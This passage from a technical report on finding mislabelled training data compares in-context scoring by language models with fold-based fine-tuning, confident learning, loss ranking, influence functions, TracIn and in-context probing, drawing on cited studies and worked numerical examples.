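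The most extreme case is in *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026), which tested models on pictures from four classes. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.12 after a handful of correct demonstrations with ordinary class names, and only partly recovered as more were added. Three other commercial models were unaffected. When the researchers replaced the class names with arbitrary labels, all four models improved with more demonstrations, so Sonnet could evidently learn a rule from the prompt.

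Some of these failures matter less for an audit. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) found that 250 to 400 demonstrations worked no better than 8 on mathematics and science questions. The longer prompts led to more answers in the wrong format, which can't happen when the auditor reads the probabilities of fixed labels. The researchers also think the models had already learned these subjects well in pretraining, and suggest saving long prompts for specialised tasks. Long prompts are therefore more likely to help with a company's own labelling policy than with school mathematics.

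Since results vary so much between models, a pilot makes sense. The auditor could have an expert check a few hundred labels, then measure how well the scores separate good labels from bad ones with 8, 32, 128 and 512 demonstrations. If the AUC stops rising at 32, the remaining budget would be better spent on repeated scoring or retrieval.

### Order and position

When all scores share one context, they also share one ordering of its examples. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites an earlier finding that reordering the demonstrations could change accuracy on reasoning tasks by about 15 percentage points in either direction. It also cites evidence that ChatGPT favoured labels listed early, whereas other studies found a bias toward labels near the end. An auditor therefore can't assume that a new model will favour early labels or late ones.

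Longer prompts may reduce the problem. According to *AdapShot*, Bertsch and colleagues found that models became less sensitive to order with more demonstrations. But that result is about accuracy, and a small shift in probability can still move an example far up or down a reviewer's list.

Li and colleagues describe a way to separate the effect of order from the effect of which demonstrations are used. They sort each set of demonstrations into a default order, by label and then alphabetically, and apply the same reshuffling to every set when comparing sets. An auditor could score 200 examples against one set in ten orders, then against ten sets in one order. Reshuffling the same demonstrations is enough if the scores vary mostly with order, but the audit needs new demonstrations if they vary mostly with the set.

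### Advertised and usable length

A model may accept a very long prompt without making good use of it. MiniMax-Text-01 scored 45.00 on *LongBench Pro* (2026), a test of long-document tasks in English and Chinese. Its developers advertise a context of 4 million tokens, but it scored lower than most of the models limited to 128,000. Chroma's *Context Rot* evaluated 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks.

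Researchers disagree about whether length itself lowers accuracy. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that accuracy fell by 24.2% in one long-context test although the model could still find the relevant text, and that it fell even when the filler was blank space. Liu found that ordinary neutral text did almost no harm. A 1.5-billion-parameter model still retrieved a hidden code from among 32,000 tokens of it with 96% to 99% accuracy. Hiding the same filler from the model's attention while leaving the gap in token positions cut accuracy to about 50%. Liu argues that models never encounter such gaps in training, so experiments that create them overstate the harm from length. Some kinds of filler do hurt, though. On multiple-choice knowledge questions, 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered the same model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%.

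The newest models are much better at finding things in long prompts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100.0% on an eight-item retrieval test between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% up to a million. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% and 73.8%, respectively. Willison (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, suggests that OpenAI may have overcome a long-standing problem with long contexts.

An audit requires a model to do more than find a passage. *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation* (2024) distinguishes tasks where the model needs only the few demonstrations most like the query from tasks where it has to learn from all of them. Most of the classification tasks in earlier tests were of the first kind. According to the summary in *AdapShot*, models handled 64,000 tokens when similar demonstrations were enough, but some got worse at 16,000 when they needed every demonstration.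 At 200 tokens per demonstration, those lengths hold about 320 and 80 demonstrations.

A near-perfect retrieval score therefore suggests that a model will notice a contradictory near-copy somewhere in a long prompt. It is weaker evidence that the model can work out an unusual labelling policy from 2,000 cases.

### Fine-tuning on folds instead

Wen and colleagues' Alpaca training set was fairly small, with 2,048 comparisons of assistant replies, but only 160 fitted in a prompt as demonstrations. Even a full prompt has just under an 8% chance of including any particular other example. Their production data was harder to fit, since a single example could take thousands of tokens.

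For that data, they replaced the prompt with fine-tuning. Instead of conditioning each label on all the others, the fold-based version of Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) conditions it on all but one section of the dataset:

1. Have the base model label every example. Where labels conflict logically, keep the one it is most confident about and change the others to fit.
2. Split the data at random into equal parts, called folds, keeping logically related examples in the same fold.
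3. Fine-tune a model on every fold but one, and use it to relabel the fold left out. Repair any conflicts as before.
4. Repeat step 3 until each fold has been left out once.
5. Merge the new labels, fine-tune on all of them, and start again from step 2 with new folds.

This takes one training run per fold per pass, plus one on the merged labels, according to the researchers' pseudocode. Their text gives a different number, the dataset size divided by the number of folds, which would mean 1,000 runs for 5,000 examples in five folds. With this method, a reward model based on Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 0.74 on a standard test after training on 512 examples and 0.79 after training on 5,000. The extra examples evidently helped, and at thousands of tokens each, 5,000 examples are far more than most prompts could hold.

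An audit can use a simpler version that skips the first step, because the labels already exist. The auditor trains one model per fold on the recorded labels outside that fold, then records the log-likelihood the model gives to the labels inside it. A single pass is enough. If there are more, each model should start from the original base model. In the pseudocode, the second pass starts from a model already trained on the merged labels, including those of the fold about to be left out. That may do no harm when the aim is to produce labels, but in an audit the model would be scoring labels it was trained on.

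Fine-tuning takes a little over a third as much compute as fresh prompts with 100 demonstrations. With five folds, each score draws on 40,000 of the dataset's 50,000 labels. Three rounds of training, the number Wen and colleagues used for their smaller models, require 120 million training tokens across the folds. A common rule of thumb is that training on a token takes three times as much compute as scoring one, so the audit takes about as much compute as scoring 370 million tokens.

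With fold-based scoring, the training data has about an 80% chance of including an example's contradictory partner, compared with 0.2% for a random prompt. But one example among 40,000 has little effect on a model's weights, while the same example in a short prompt may change the prediction completely. Fold-based scores are therefore better for finding labels that break a general rule, and prompts built from retrieved neighbours are better for finding pairs that contradict each other. If related examples are kept in the same fold, as in ICM, they are never in the training data used to score each other, so the auditor would have to check those pairs with logical rules.

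Prompting is the better choice when the dataset is small or the model already understands the task. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models*, three demonstrations were as effective as fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. With more data, fine-tuning kept improving while prompting got worse. Shrivastava and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning benefited from a larger set of correct labels. Fine-tuning makes most sense when the examples are long, the categories are numerous, or the labelling policy has more exceptions than a few hundred demonstrations can cover.

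It also requires a model that the auditor can train. OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service and no longer accepts new users, so most auditors would have to use an open-weight model.

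## How does confident learning find label errors, and can it use in-context probabilities?

*Confident learning* estimates how many labels in a dataset are wrong and where an auditor should stop flagging examples. Fine-tuning on folds provides neither estimate, although it scores every example with a model that never saw its label. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, combined several older ideas into the method and released it as a free software package called cleanlab. The method needs only the recorded labels and, for each example, a probability for every permitted label. A prompted language model can produce these probabilities, so in principle it could replace the trained classifier.

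### From probabilities to a list of suspects

The method has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on folds, a procedure called cross-validation, to get *out-of-sample probabilities* for every example, meaning predictions from a model that didn't see its label in training. Northcutt and colleagues mostly used four folds.
2. Set a threshold for each class.
3. Sort the examples into a table by recorded label and suspected true label. The suspected label is the class whose threshold the example's probability reaches. If it reaches several thresholds, choose the most probable of those classes. If it reaches none, leave the example out.
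4. Scale each row of the table so that it adds up to the number of examples with that recorded label.
5. Flag examples according to one of several rules.

The threshold is the classifier's average confidence in a class on the examples that carry its label:

threshold for class *j* = mean of P(*j* | input) over all examples with given label *j*

Suppose the threshold is 0.85 for "safe" and 0.70 for "unsafe". If a message labeled "safe" gets a probability of 0.78 for "unsafe" and 0.22 for "safe", it reaches only the "unsafe" threshold, so the method counts it as an unsafe message with a "safe" label. If a message labeled "unsafe" gets 0.78 for "safe", it reaches neither threshold, so the method leaves it out of the table. The classifier is usually more confident than that about safe messages, so 0.78 is weak evidence that the message is safe.

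With two labels, this amounts to a separate cut-off for each class. Messages recorded as safe are flagged as possible label errors when their label's probability is 0.30 or less (a log-likelihood of −1.20), and messages recorded as unsafe are flagged when it is 0.15 or less (−1.90). The ranking within each class doesn't change.

Here is an invented table for 10,000 messages:

| Recorded label | Confidently safe | Confidently unsafe | Left out | Total |
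|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,880 | 120 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Unsafe | 30 | 570 | 400 | 1,000 |

Step 4 assumes that the 3,400 messages left out have the same mix of errors as the others in their row. Multiplying the first row by 1.5 gives 180 unsafe messages with a "safe" label, and multiplying the second by 1.67 gives 50 safe messages with an "unsafe" label. The estimated error rate is 230 in 10,000, or 2.3%. About 16% of the unsafe messages have the wrong label, compared with 0.6% of the safe ones.

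The paper's default rule flags the 150 messages in the two error cells. *Prune by class* uses the scaled totals to flag the 180 messages recorded as safe and the 50 recorded as unsafe whose recorded labels have the lowest probabilities. *Prune by noise rate* flags the examples with the widest gap between the two labels' probabilities for each pair of recorded and suspected labels. Its selections can differ from those of prune by class only when there are three or more classes. An auditor can also flag only the examples that both pruning rules select. The baseline flags every example whose most probable label isn't the recorded one, without using the thresholds. Northcutt and colleagues found that sorting the flagged examples by margin worked well.

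### When the flags are exact

Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the method finds all the wrong labels and no others. Every example must have one true label. Annotators' mistakes must depend only on the true class, so annotators must be as likely to mislabel a blatant threat as a veiled one. Each label must also be more common among examples that truly belong to its class than among examples of any other class.

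The probabilities must also be accurate enough. Ideally, each equals the rate at which annotators give that label to examples of the same true class. Every unsafe message would then get identical probabilities, which no real classifier produces. Two further results allow for some error, provided that no example reaches two thresholds at once. The probabilities for a whole class can be too high or too low by a constant amount or proportion, because the threshold shifts with them. Individual probabilities can also be wrong, as long as the error doesn't move any of them across its threshold. If a mislabelled message should get 0.78 for "unsafe", the method still catches it at 0.71 but misses it at 0.69.

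*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes two ways confident learning can fail on real data. The probability of the true class may fall below its threshold, or the probability of another class may reach the threshold for that class. If that other class is the recorded label, the wrong label can be accepted as correct.

The method did well on artificial errors that fit the assumptions. Northcutt and colleagues randomly changed 20% or 40% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, confusing some classes more often than others. The default rule found 84% to 91% of the wrong labels, and 67% to 78% of the labels it flagged were wrong. Northcutt and colleagues also applied confident learning to the original labels of ImageNet, a much larger photo collection. People who checked 500 flagged images found a problem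 with 58% of them, but some of these images showed several objects or belonged to overlapping categories.

The ImageNet table was also useful for finding contradictions between whole categories. It counted 437 images labelled as green lizards as chameleons, and 435 labelled as chameleons as green lizards. Either the annotators had no consistent rule for telling the two apart, or the classifier couldn't distinguish them. An auditor who finds such a pair in a company's data should check the labelling guidelines before correcting individual examples.

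### Ranking by loss

An auditor can skip the thresholds and rank examples by loss, as Chong and colleagues did in 2022 with fine-tuned language models. They also compared loss ranking with confident learning, using classifiers that had no pretraining. On film reviews, the area under the precision-recall curve (roughly the average precision) was 0.58 for loss ranking and 0.24 for confident learning. On product reviews, the values were 0.39 and 0.31.

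Most of the gain seems to have come from the better models. Applying confident learning to the combined probabilities of three pretrained models left the result at 0.68 on tweets and raised it from 0.61 to 0.62 on sentence pairs. On the reviews, the result fell sharply, partly because confident learning lists a limited number of suspected errors and doesn't rank the remaining examples. Across 13 models, those with higher scores on a general test of language understanding also tended to find label errors better, which is encouraging for audits that use large language models.

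Measured precision also depends on who checks the flags. In an earlier check of 1,310 film reviews that confident learning had flagged, 725 labels lacked majority support among crowd workers. Chong and colleagues noticed that some workers spent too little time reading, so they added screening conditions and repeated the check. The number fell to 541 for film reviews, and from 732 to 510 out of 1,000 for product reviews.

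### Why human mistakes are harder to find

Chong and colleagues created realistic errors from datasets in which several people had labelled the same examples. In one version, they replaced some final labels with ones that dissenting annotators had chosen. In another, they used the dissenting labels of one randomly chosen annotator, which preserved that person's habits. The losses of these errors overlapped with those of correct labels, while random flips stood out.

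People's labeling mistakes recur on similar texts, unlike random label flips, so a classifier can learn them. If annotators mark veiled threats as safe, a classifier trained on three folds learns to do the same and gives "safe" a high probability on the veiled threats in the fourth. Cross-validation keeps an example's own label out of training, but the training folds still contain the same mistake on similar examples.

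Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, found a similar difference with photographs. They flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels, then measured the share of wrong labels they missed. With half of CIFAR-10's labels changed at random, confident learning's default rule missed 12.4% of the errors. It missed 27.8% on a version where 40% of the labels were real human mistakes.

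### Simpler scores often do better

Pickler and colleagues tested detection methods in 17 settings with image or tabular data. The most reliable method averages an example's predicted probabilities over every round of training, then computes the margin. The table compares it with the margin after the last round and with confident learning's default rule, which used cross-validation. Lower numbers are better.

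| Data | Share of labels wrong | Missed by confident learning | Missed by last-round margin | Missed by margin of averaged probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 20% | 23.8% | 9.4% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10, human errors | 9% | 52.5% | 33.4% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10, human errors | 40% | 27.8% | 15.0% | 12.6% |
| Clothing photographs | 38% | 41.6% | 30.5% | 28.4% |
| Food photographs | 19% | 66.3% | 46.2% | 35.1% |

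This comparison is somewhat unfair to confident learning, which normally determines how many labels to flag. The researchers therefore repeated the image tests using the number it produced. The averaged margin still missed fewer errors in every test, though the difference was only two percentage points on the clothing photographs.

Averaging probabilities usually worked as well as averaging log-probabilities, and sometimes much better. When each wrong label came from one particular other class, ranking by average probability missed 8.1% of CIFAR-10's errors, compared with 15.6% for average log-probability. This is some reason to average probabilities when combining in-context scores from several prompts, although prompts may behave differently from training rounds.

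Cross-validation didn't reliably help. For most methods, it was better to train one model on the whole dataset and record its predictions before it memorised the labels. Pickler and colleagues suggest that models trained on folds are weaker because they have less data. One fold's model may also be more confident than another's, which would distort a combined ranking. An in-context audit still has to leave the scored example out of the context so that the model can't copy it.

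None of these methods worked well when most of the labels in a class were wrong. In one clothing category, 1,185 of the 1,334 labels were errors, and most methods did no better than chance. The benchmark excluded text and pretrained language models, so it doesn't contradict Chong and colleagues' finding that pretraining helps.

*Dataset cartography* (Swayamdipta and colleagues) also uses predictions made during training. It records the probability of each example's given label after every round, then computes the mean and standard deviation. Examples with a low mean and little variation are the most likely to be mislabelled, because the model has consistently failed to learn their labels. The method needs only one training run, but the model may memorise wrong labels during it. An in-context audit has no training rounds, but it could compute the same two statistics across different sets of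 demonstrations.

*Data filtering methods for training language models* compares cartography with confident learning on three Russian text collections. The researchers removed the flagged examples, retrained a classifier and measured macro-F1.

| Collection | Training examples | Removed by confident learning | Change in F1 | Removed by cartography | Change in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in forum messages | 49,123 | 3.8% | −0.003 | 9.3% | −0.009 |
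| Acceptable and unacceptable sentences | 8,524 | 18.4% | −0.037 | 14.5% | −0.020 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 2,337 | 35.5% | +0.013 | 11.0% | −0.000 |

Only one of the six filtered datasets produced a better classifier. Filtering beat random removal of the same number of examples in five of the six comparisons, so the flags weren't arbitrary. But the results may vary a lot between runs. On the smallest collection, removing just 256 random examples lowered F1 by 0.059, which makes the gain of 0.013 hard to interpret.

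The researchers attribute the 35.5% removal rate to poor annotation. A weak classifier could also explain it, since the classifier's F1 was only 0.64 on a two-label task and it would have disagreed with many correct labels. On the sentence-acceptability data, 1,289 of the 1,567 examples that confident learning removed came from the rarer "unacceptable" class. Nobody checked how many of the removed labels were wrong.

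### A dataset that people checked in full

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a human review of all of RVL-CDIP, a dataset of 400,000 scanned pages from tobacco litigation, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking the pages against written criteria, which the original dataset had lacked. In the 40,000-page test set, 11.8% of the labels were wrong or uncertain.

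With confident learning, the figure was 2.0% to 6.0%, depending on which of eleven classifiers supplied the probabilities. With cleanlab's default settings, the flags had a precision of 39.7% to 57.1% and a recall of 10.5% to 22.8%. Inspecting as many pages as there were bad labels, starting with the lowest cleanlab quality scores, found 34.5% to 40.0% of the bad labels. The classifiers were trained on the separate training set, without cross-validation.

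They attribute the low recall to consistent mistakes. Nobody had defined the boundary between letters and memos, and reviewers moved 3,878 "letters" to other categories, 3,253 of them to memos. The training pages contained the same mistakes, so the classifiers learned them. Among test pages recorded as letters, 30.7% had bad labels, and confident learning found only 12.3% of those. Near-copies may have made this worse, since about 35% of the test pages closely matched a training page.

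The most accurate classifier agreed with 94.8% of the recorded labels but found the fewest errors, catching only 10.5% of the incorrect labels. Chong and colleagues found that better models detected more errors, but they judged the models on a separate language test. Reproducing the audited dataset's mistakes raises a model's accuracy on that dataset, so this accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a model for an audit.

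Larson and Leach also had language models classify the pages' text without training or demonstrations. They didn't use these models to find errors, but we can roughly estimate from their accuracy figures how well that would have worked. Given only the category names, Llama 4 Maverick matched 67.6% of all recorded labels and 73.5% of the correct ones. Flagging every mismatch would have caught about 76% of the bad labels, and about 28% of the flagged labels would have been bad.

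That recall is much higher than confident learning's, perhaps because Llama hadn't trained on the other pages' labels and so hadn't learned their conventions. But Llama would have flagged almost a third of the pages, about five times as many as confident learning flagged with any classifier. So these figures don't show which approach would find more errors for the same amount of reviewing.

### Replacing the classifier with a prompt

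The auditor can use in-context probabilities by replacing only the first step of confident learning. The auditor scores the examples against a shared context as before, but records the rescaled probability of every permitted label, not just the given one. The thresholds, table and flagging rules stay the same.

Confident learning doesn't work for free-text answers, and it is less informative for pairs of replies labelled "first is better" or "second is better". If the replies are in random order, these labels don't correspond to real classes. The thresholds could correct a model's bias toward one position, but the table wouldn't show which kinds of reply annotators tend to misjudge.

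The closest working example is TabPFN, a model for tabular data that, according to *TabPFN* (2025), shares its transformer architecture and in-context learning with large language models. *A Closer Look at TabPFN v2* (2025) divides a table into folds and has the model predict the hidden labels of one fold, using the other folds as labelled context. This is an in-context version of cross-validation, but the paper uses it to extract features, not to find errors.

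TabPFN is also robust to random errors in its context. In *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026), TabPFN's ability to separate two classes didn't decline with up to 35% of the labels flipped. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) found that the model's advantage over simpler classifiers grew as random noise increased to 20%. Language models may be less robust, since Mistral-7B's accuracy dropped sharply when Kang and colleagues flipped labels in its prompt.

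Leaving an example out of the prompt doesn't remove it from the model's pretraining data. If the model was pretrained on a public dataset with its labels, it may assign a high probability to a wrong label that it has memorized. The risk is lower for datasets that are private or newer than the model.

The demonstrations can also pass on the annotators' shared mistakes. A model could learn to label memos as letters, as the RVL-CDIP classifiers did, if the prompt contains enough memos labelled that way. Using no demonstrations avoids this, but then the model can't learn a legitimate house policy either. An auditor could score every label both with and without demonstrations. A label that is probable only with them reflects either a local policy or a shared mistake, and someone who knows the guidelines could tell which.

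Confident learning's thresholds can partly correct for poor calibration because they shift with the model's probabilities. Suppose a prompt lowers every probability of "unsafe" by 0.10. The threshold falls from 0.70 to 0.60, and the probability for the message falls from 0.78 to 0.68, so the method still flags it. The thresholds can't correct a bias that varies between examples, as it may when each example has its own retrieved neighbours. A shared context therefore suits confident learning better.

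Overconfidence can change which examples are flagged even when it affects every example in the same way. Suppose three messages recorded as unsafe have probabilities of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 for that label. Their mean is 0.70, so a message recorded as safe with a probability of 0.69 for "unsafe" is not flagged. If a more confident model raises the three values to 0.77, 0.93 and 0.98, the mean becomes 0.89. The fourth message's probability rises to 0.92, so the method now flags it. A median threshold would rise to 0.93, and the message would still not be flagged. Northcutt and colleagues mention percentile thresholds as an option for future work, and such thresholds look worth trying with in-context probabilities.

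There is some evidence that a language model's confidence helps identify wrong labels. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found that when language models disagreed with crowd workers, the models were right more often the more confident they were. For ratings of summaries, a model counted as right if its answer was closer to an expert's than the crowd workers' answer was.

No published study appears to have run confident learning on a language model's in-context probabilities and checked the flagged labels against known errors. Chong and colleagues' results suggest that the method's thresholds would add little to a ranking from a strong pretrained model. The thresholds might still stop one class from dominating the reviewer's list, a problem that Chibane and colleagues found in uncalibrated detectors. The estimated error rate is less reliable, because it was two to six times too low on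 RVL-CDIP, and demonstrations that share the annotators' mistakes could also make it too low. Having an expert check a random sample of the labels would give a more reliable estimate.

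## How do influence methods find bad examples, and can prompting stand in for them?

To assess a label, influence methods estimate whether learning from that example makes a model better or worse at predicting another. Confident learning and the leave-one-out score instead use how well a model predicts the label itself.

The direct way to measure an example's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the two versions. Doing this for every example in a dataset of 50,000 takes 50,000 training runs. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapts an older shortcut from statistics that needs only one trained model.

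### Influence and its sign

The *influence* of a training example on a test example is the estimated change in the model's loss on the test example if the training example had more weight in training:

influence = ∇L(test example)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(training example)

L is the loss, the negative log-probability of the recorded label. Its gradient, ∇L, lists how quickly the loss rises as each model parameter increases. The Hessian, H, contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which measure how steeply that loss climbs as the parameters move away from their trained values. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, gives more influence to examples that affect parameters the rest of the data does little to determine.

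With this sign convention, a training example with positive influence helps, because it lowers the loss on the test example. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front, so a positive value in their paper means the training example raises the loss. The test example can be any example whose label the auditor trusts.

### A classifier with two parameters

Suppose a logistic regression classifier has one parameter for the word "recipe" and one for "poison", and each of 100 training messages contains exactly one of these words. Annotators labelled 72 of the 80 "recipe" messages safe and 8 unsafe. They labelled 18 of the 20 "poison" messages unsafe and 2 safe. Assume the less common label in each group is wrong. After training, the classifier gives the more common label in each group a probability of 0.9.

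The size of a message's gradient is one minus the probability of its recorded label, so it is 0.1 for a right label and 0.9 for a wrong one. The Hessian has one diagonal entry for each word, equal to the share of messages containing that word times 0.9 × 0.1. This is 0.072 for "recipe" and 0.018 for "poison". The off-diagonal entries are zero because no message contains both words, so multiplying by the inverse Hessian means dividing each word's part of the gradient by that word's diagonal entry.

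The test message in this table is a correctly labelled one with the same word as the training message.

| Training message | Gradient (recipe, poison) | Gradient product with test message | Influence on test message | Influence on itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "recipe", safe (right) | (0.1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| "recipe", unsafe (wrong) | (−0.9, 0) | −0.09 | −1.25 | 11.25 |
| "poison", unsafe (right) | (0, −0.1) | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
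| "poison", safe (wrong) | (0, 0.9) | −0.09 | −5.00 | 45.00 |

Each message carries a hundredth of the total weight, so removing a "poison" message wrongly labelled safe should lower the loss on the test message by 5.00/100 = 0.050. Retraining without that message raises the probability of the right label from 18/20 to 18/19, which lowers the loss by 0.051, so the estimate is nearly exact.

The wrong labels have the same loss in both groups, but those on "poison" messages have four times the influence because only a quarter as many messages contain that word. The same is true of the right labels. Ranking by influence therefore places rare kinds of example higher, which helps when the harmful class is rare but also moves correctly labelled anomalies up the list.

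Influence estimates are less accurate for neural networks. Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss for a small image network, using the 100 most influential training images. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) ran a harder test on four image datasets, retraining the model 100 times, each time without a random half of the training data. The rank correlation between the model's actual outputs and those predicted from influence was 0.43 to 0.50.

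The other difficulty is the amount of computation required. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters, or 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters. Approximations avoid writing it out in full, but one common method can need thousands of steps, each taking at least as much computation as a gradient.

### Gradient products and TracIn

The cheapest fix is to leave the Hessian out:

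gradient product = ∇L(test example) · ∇L(training example)

One training step on an example moves the parameters by −η∇L(training example), where η is the learning rate. If the step is small, the loss on the test example falls by about η times the gradient product. In the table, a step with η = 0.1 on a correctly labelled message lowers the test loss by 0.001, while the same step on a mislabelled one raises it by 0.009.

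Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, add up these effects over the whole of training. Their method, TracIn, would ideally compute the product every time the model trains on the example. In practice, it uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

TracIn = Σ over checkpoints of η × ∇L(test example) · ∇L(training example)

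On a small network for handwritten digits, the first-order estimate for each step had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual change in loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using checkpoints instead of every step loses some of this accuracy. The choice of checkpoint also matters. On CIFAR-10, an early checkpoint identified more mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one identified more mislabelled trucks, probably because the network learned those classes at different times. Checkpoints saved after training has converged add little, because the gradients are tiny by then.

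TracIn has an advantage on datasets with near-copies because it counts each copy's contribution. The original formula estimates the effect of removing one example, which is small when a near-copy remains.

### Self-influence as a sign of a wrong label

Auditors often have no trusted test examples, but they can still use *self-influence*, the influence of an example on itself. The model would usually predict a correct label well without training on that example, because the data contains many others like it. A wrong label has less support from the rest of the data, so the model has to learn it from that example alone. In the two-parameter classifier, self-influence was about 80 times higher for wrong labels than for right ones in the same group.

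Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 emails marked as spam or legitimate. Checking emails in order of self-influence found the flipped labels faster than checking those with the highest loss first. Garima and colleagues changed 10% of CIFAR-10's labels to the wrong class that a trained network gave the highest probability. The first 20% of TracIn's self-influence ranking contained over 80% of the errors, compared with under 50% for the original influence formula and another older method. A reviewer would still have to check 10,000 images to find just over 4,000 errors.

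Zhu and Cangelosi ranked the original labels of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and judged 16 of the top 20 images to be mislabelled or ambiguous. That is encouraging, but the count combines the two groups, and a barely legible 2 with the right label is an anomaly rather than a label error. Anyone who can alter the training data or the model may be able to manipulate influence scores.

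### In-context probing

*In-context probing* replaces the training step with a prompt. The auditor gives a model a set of test questions with known answers, first with no demonstrations and then with one training example as the only demonstration:

probing score = share of test examples for which log P(answer | training example, question) > log P(answer | question)

If the demonstration makes the known answer more likely for 83 of 100 test questions, its score is 0.83. The auditor doesn't need access to the model's gradients.

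Li, Hui and colleagues (2023) used this score to choose instruction data in *One-Shot Learning as Instruction Data Prospector for Large Language Models*. They scored all 52,002 Alpaca examples against 1,000 test examples drawn from the same dataset, then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the examples that scored above or below various cut-offs. A language model judge compared the fine-tuned models' replies with those of an older OpenAI model.

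| Training data | Examples | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| All of Alpaca | 52,002 | 25.4% |
| Score of 0.5 or less | 9,542 | 11.0% |
| Score above 0.5 | 42,460 | 26.1% |
| Score above 0.8 | 7,525 | 32.5% |
| Score above 0.85 | 619 | 28.2% |

The low-scoring examples made much worse training data than a similar number of high-scoring ones. Length may explain part of the difference, since automatic judges tend to rate long replies higher. The model trained on examples scoring above 0.8 wrote replies about 30% longer than the model trained on the full dataset, and the model trained on low-scoring examples wrote the shortest replies.

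A cut-off chosen for one model may not suit another. Llama 2 7B gave 2,411 Alpaca examples scores above 0.85, while Mistral 7B gave 23,147 examples scores above that cut-off.

In-context probing measures whether an example helps the model predict others, whereas the leave-one-out score measures whether the others help the model predict that example. The two measures can easily disagree. For example, a correct answer to a trivial question is easy to predict but may not help the model predict others, and an answer with a factual mistake may still help with other questions if it shows the right format.

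In *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution* (Jiao, Gao and colleagues, 2025), one test request asked for an array of the first ten prime numbers. In-context probing ranked a request for a random string of letters and another for a random password among the five best demonstrations. Neither involves primes, but both replies begin with "Here is" and then give a short piece of text, like the reply to the test request. Random labels in demonstrations often do little harm to accuracy, so a wrong answer in a familiar format could well get a high score. This makes in-context probing a better test of a demonstration's usefulness than of its correctness.

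It also doesn't save much compute compared with leave-one-out scoring. With 50,000 training examples, 100 test examples and 200 tokens in each, a model has to process 1.01 billion tokens, even if it reads each demonstration only once. Leave-one-out scoring with 100 fresh demonstrations per example requires the same number. It does save compute compared with methods that need gradients.

### Why a demonstration might act like a training step

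Jiao and colleagues explain the success of in-context probing by linking it to the gradient product. Their argument has three steps:

1. A small training step on an example lowers the loss on a test example roughly in proportion to the gradient product of the two.
2. In a simplified attention layer, the part of a language model that combines information from different tokens, a demonstration adds a term to the output. Earlier work showed that this term has the same form as a change to the layer's weights after one step of training on the demonstration.
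3. If the whole model behaves like this simplified layer, showing it an example should change the likelihood of a test answer much as a training step would. In-context probing should then rank examples in about the same order as the gradient product.

The argument is weakest between the second and third steps. The simplified layer omits the softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions that add up to one, and the argument barely covers the model's other layers. Jiao and colleagues treat the third step as a hypothesis and test it.

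The experiment used 100 Alpaca instructions as test examples and scored four kinds of training data with two models, Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-3B. It also measured how one real training step on each training example affected the test answers. The table gives rank correlations, with Pythia's first and Llama's second.

| Training data | Probing and gradient product | Probing and one training step | One training step and gradient product |
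|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca instructions | 0.73, 0.54 | 0.61, 0.36 | 0.78, 0.57 |
| Short questions | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.13 | 0.78, 0.87 |
| Questions about a document | 0.21, 0.13 | 0.17, 0.26 | 0.86, 0.88 |
| Pretraining text | 0.07, 0.12 | 0.03, 0.05 | 0.65, 0.63 |

In-context probing and the gradient product ranked examples fairly similarly when the training and test tasks matched, but their rankings had almost nothing in common when the tasks differed. The values in the last column stay high throughout, so the gradient product remains a good estimate of a real training step. The claim that a demonstration acts like a training step therefore fails when the tasks differ.

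Even the results for matching tasks don't fully fit the argument. If in-context probing resembles the gradient product because both imitate a training step, it should resemble the real training step at least as closely. On Alpaca, it resembled the gradient product more closely than the real step for both models. In-context probing and the gradient product may agree partly for some other reason, such as both giving higher scores to certain formats.

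Within a single task, agreement also fell as the wording of the training and test examples became less similar. Similar wording didn't restore agreement when the tasks differed. Jiao and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a small transformer trained to solve linear regression problems, where they could control similarity exactly. Agreement was again high when the task was the same, but it broke down as they added demonstrations to the prompt, up to 40. We can therefore conclude little from this argument about an audit that uses 100 demonstrations at once.

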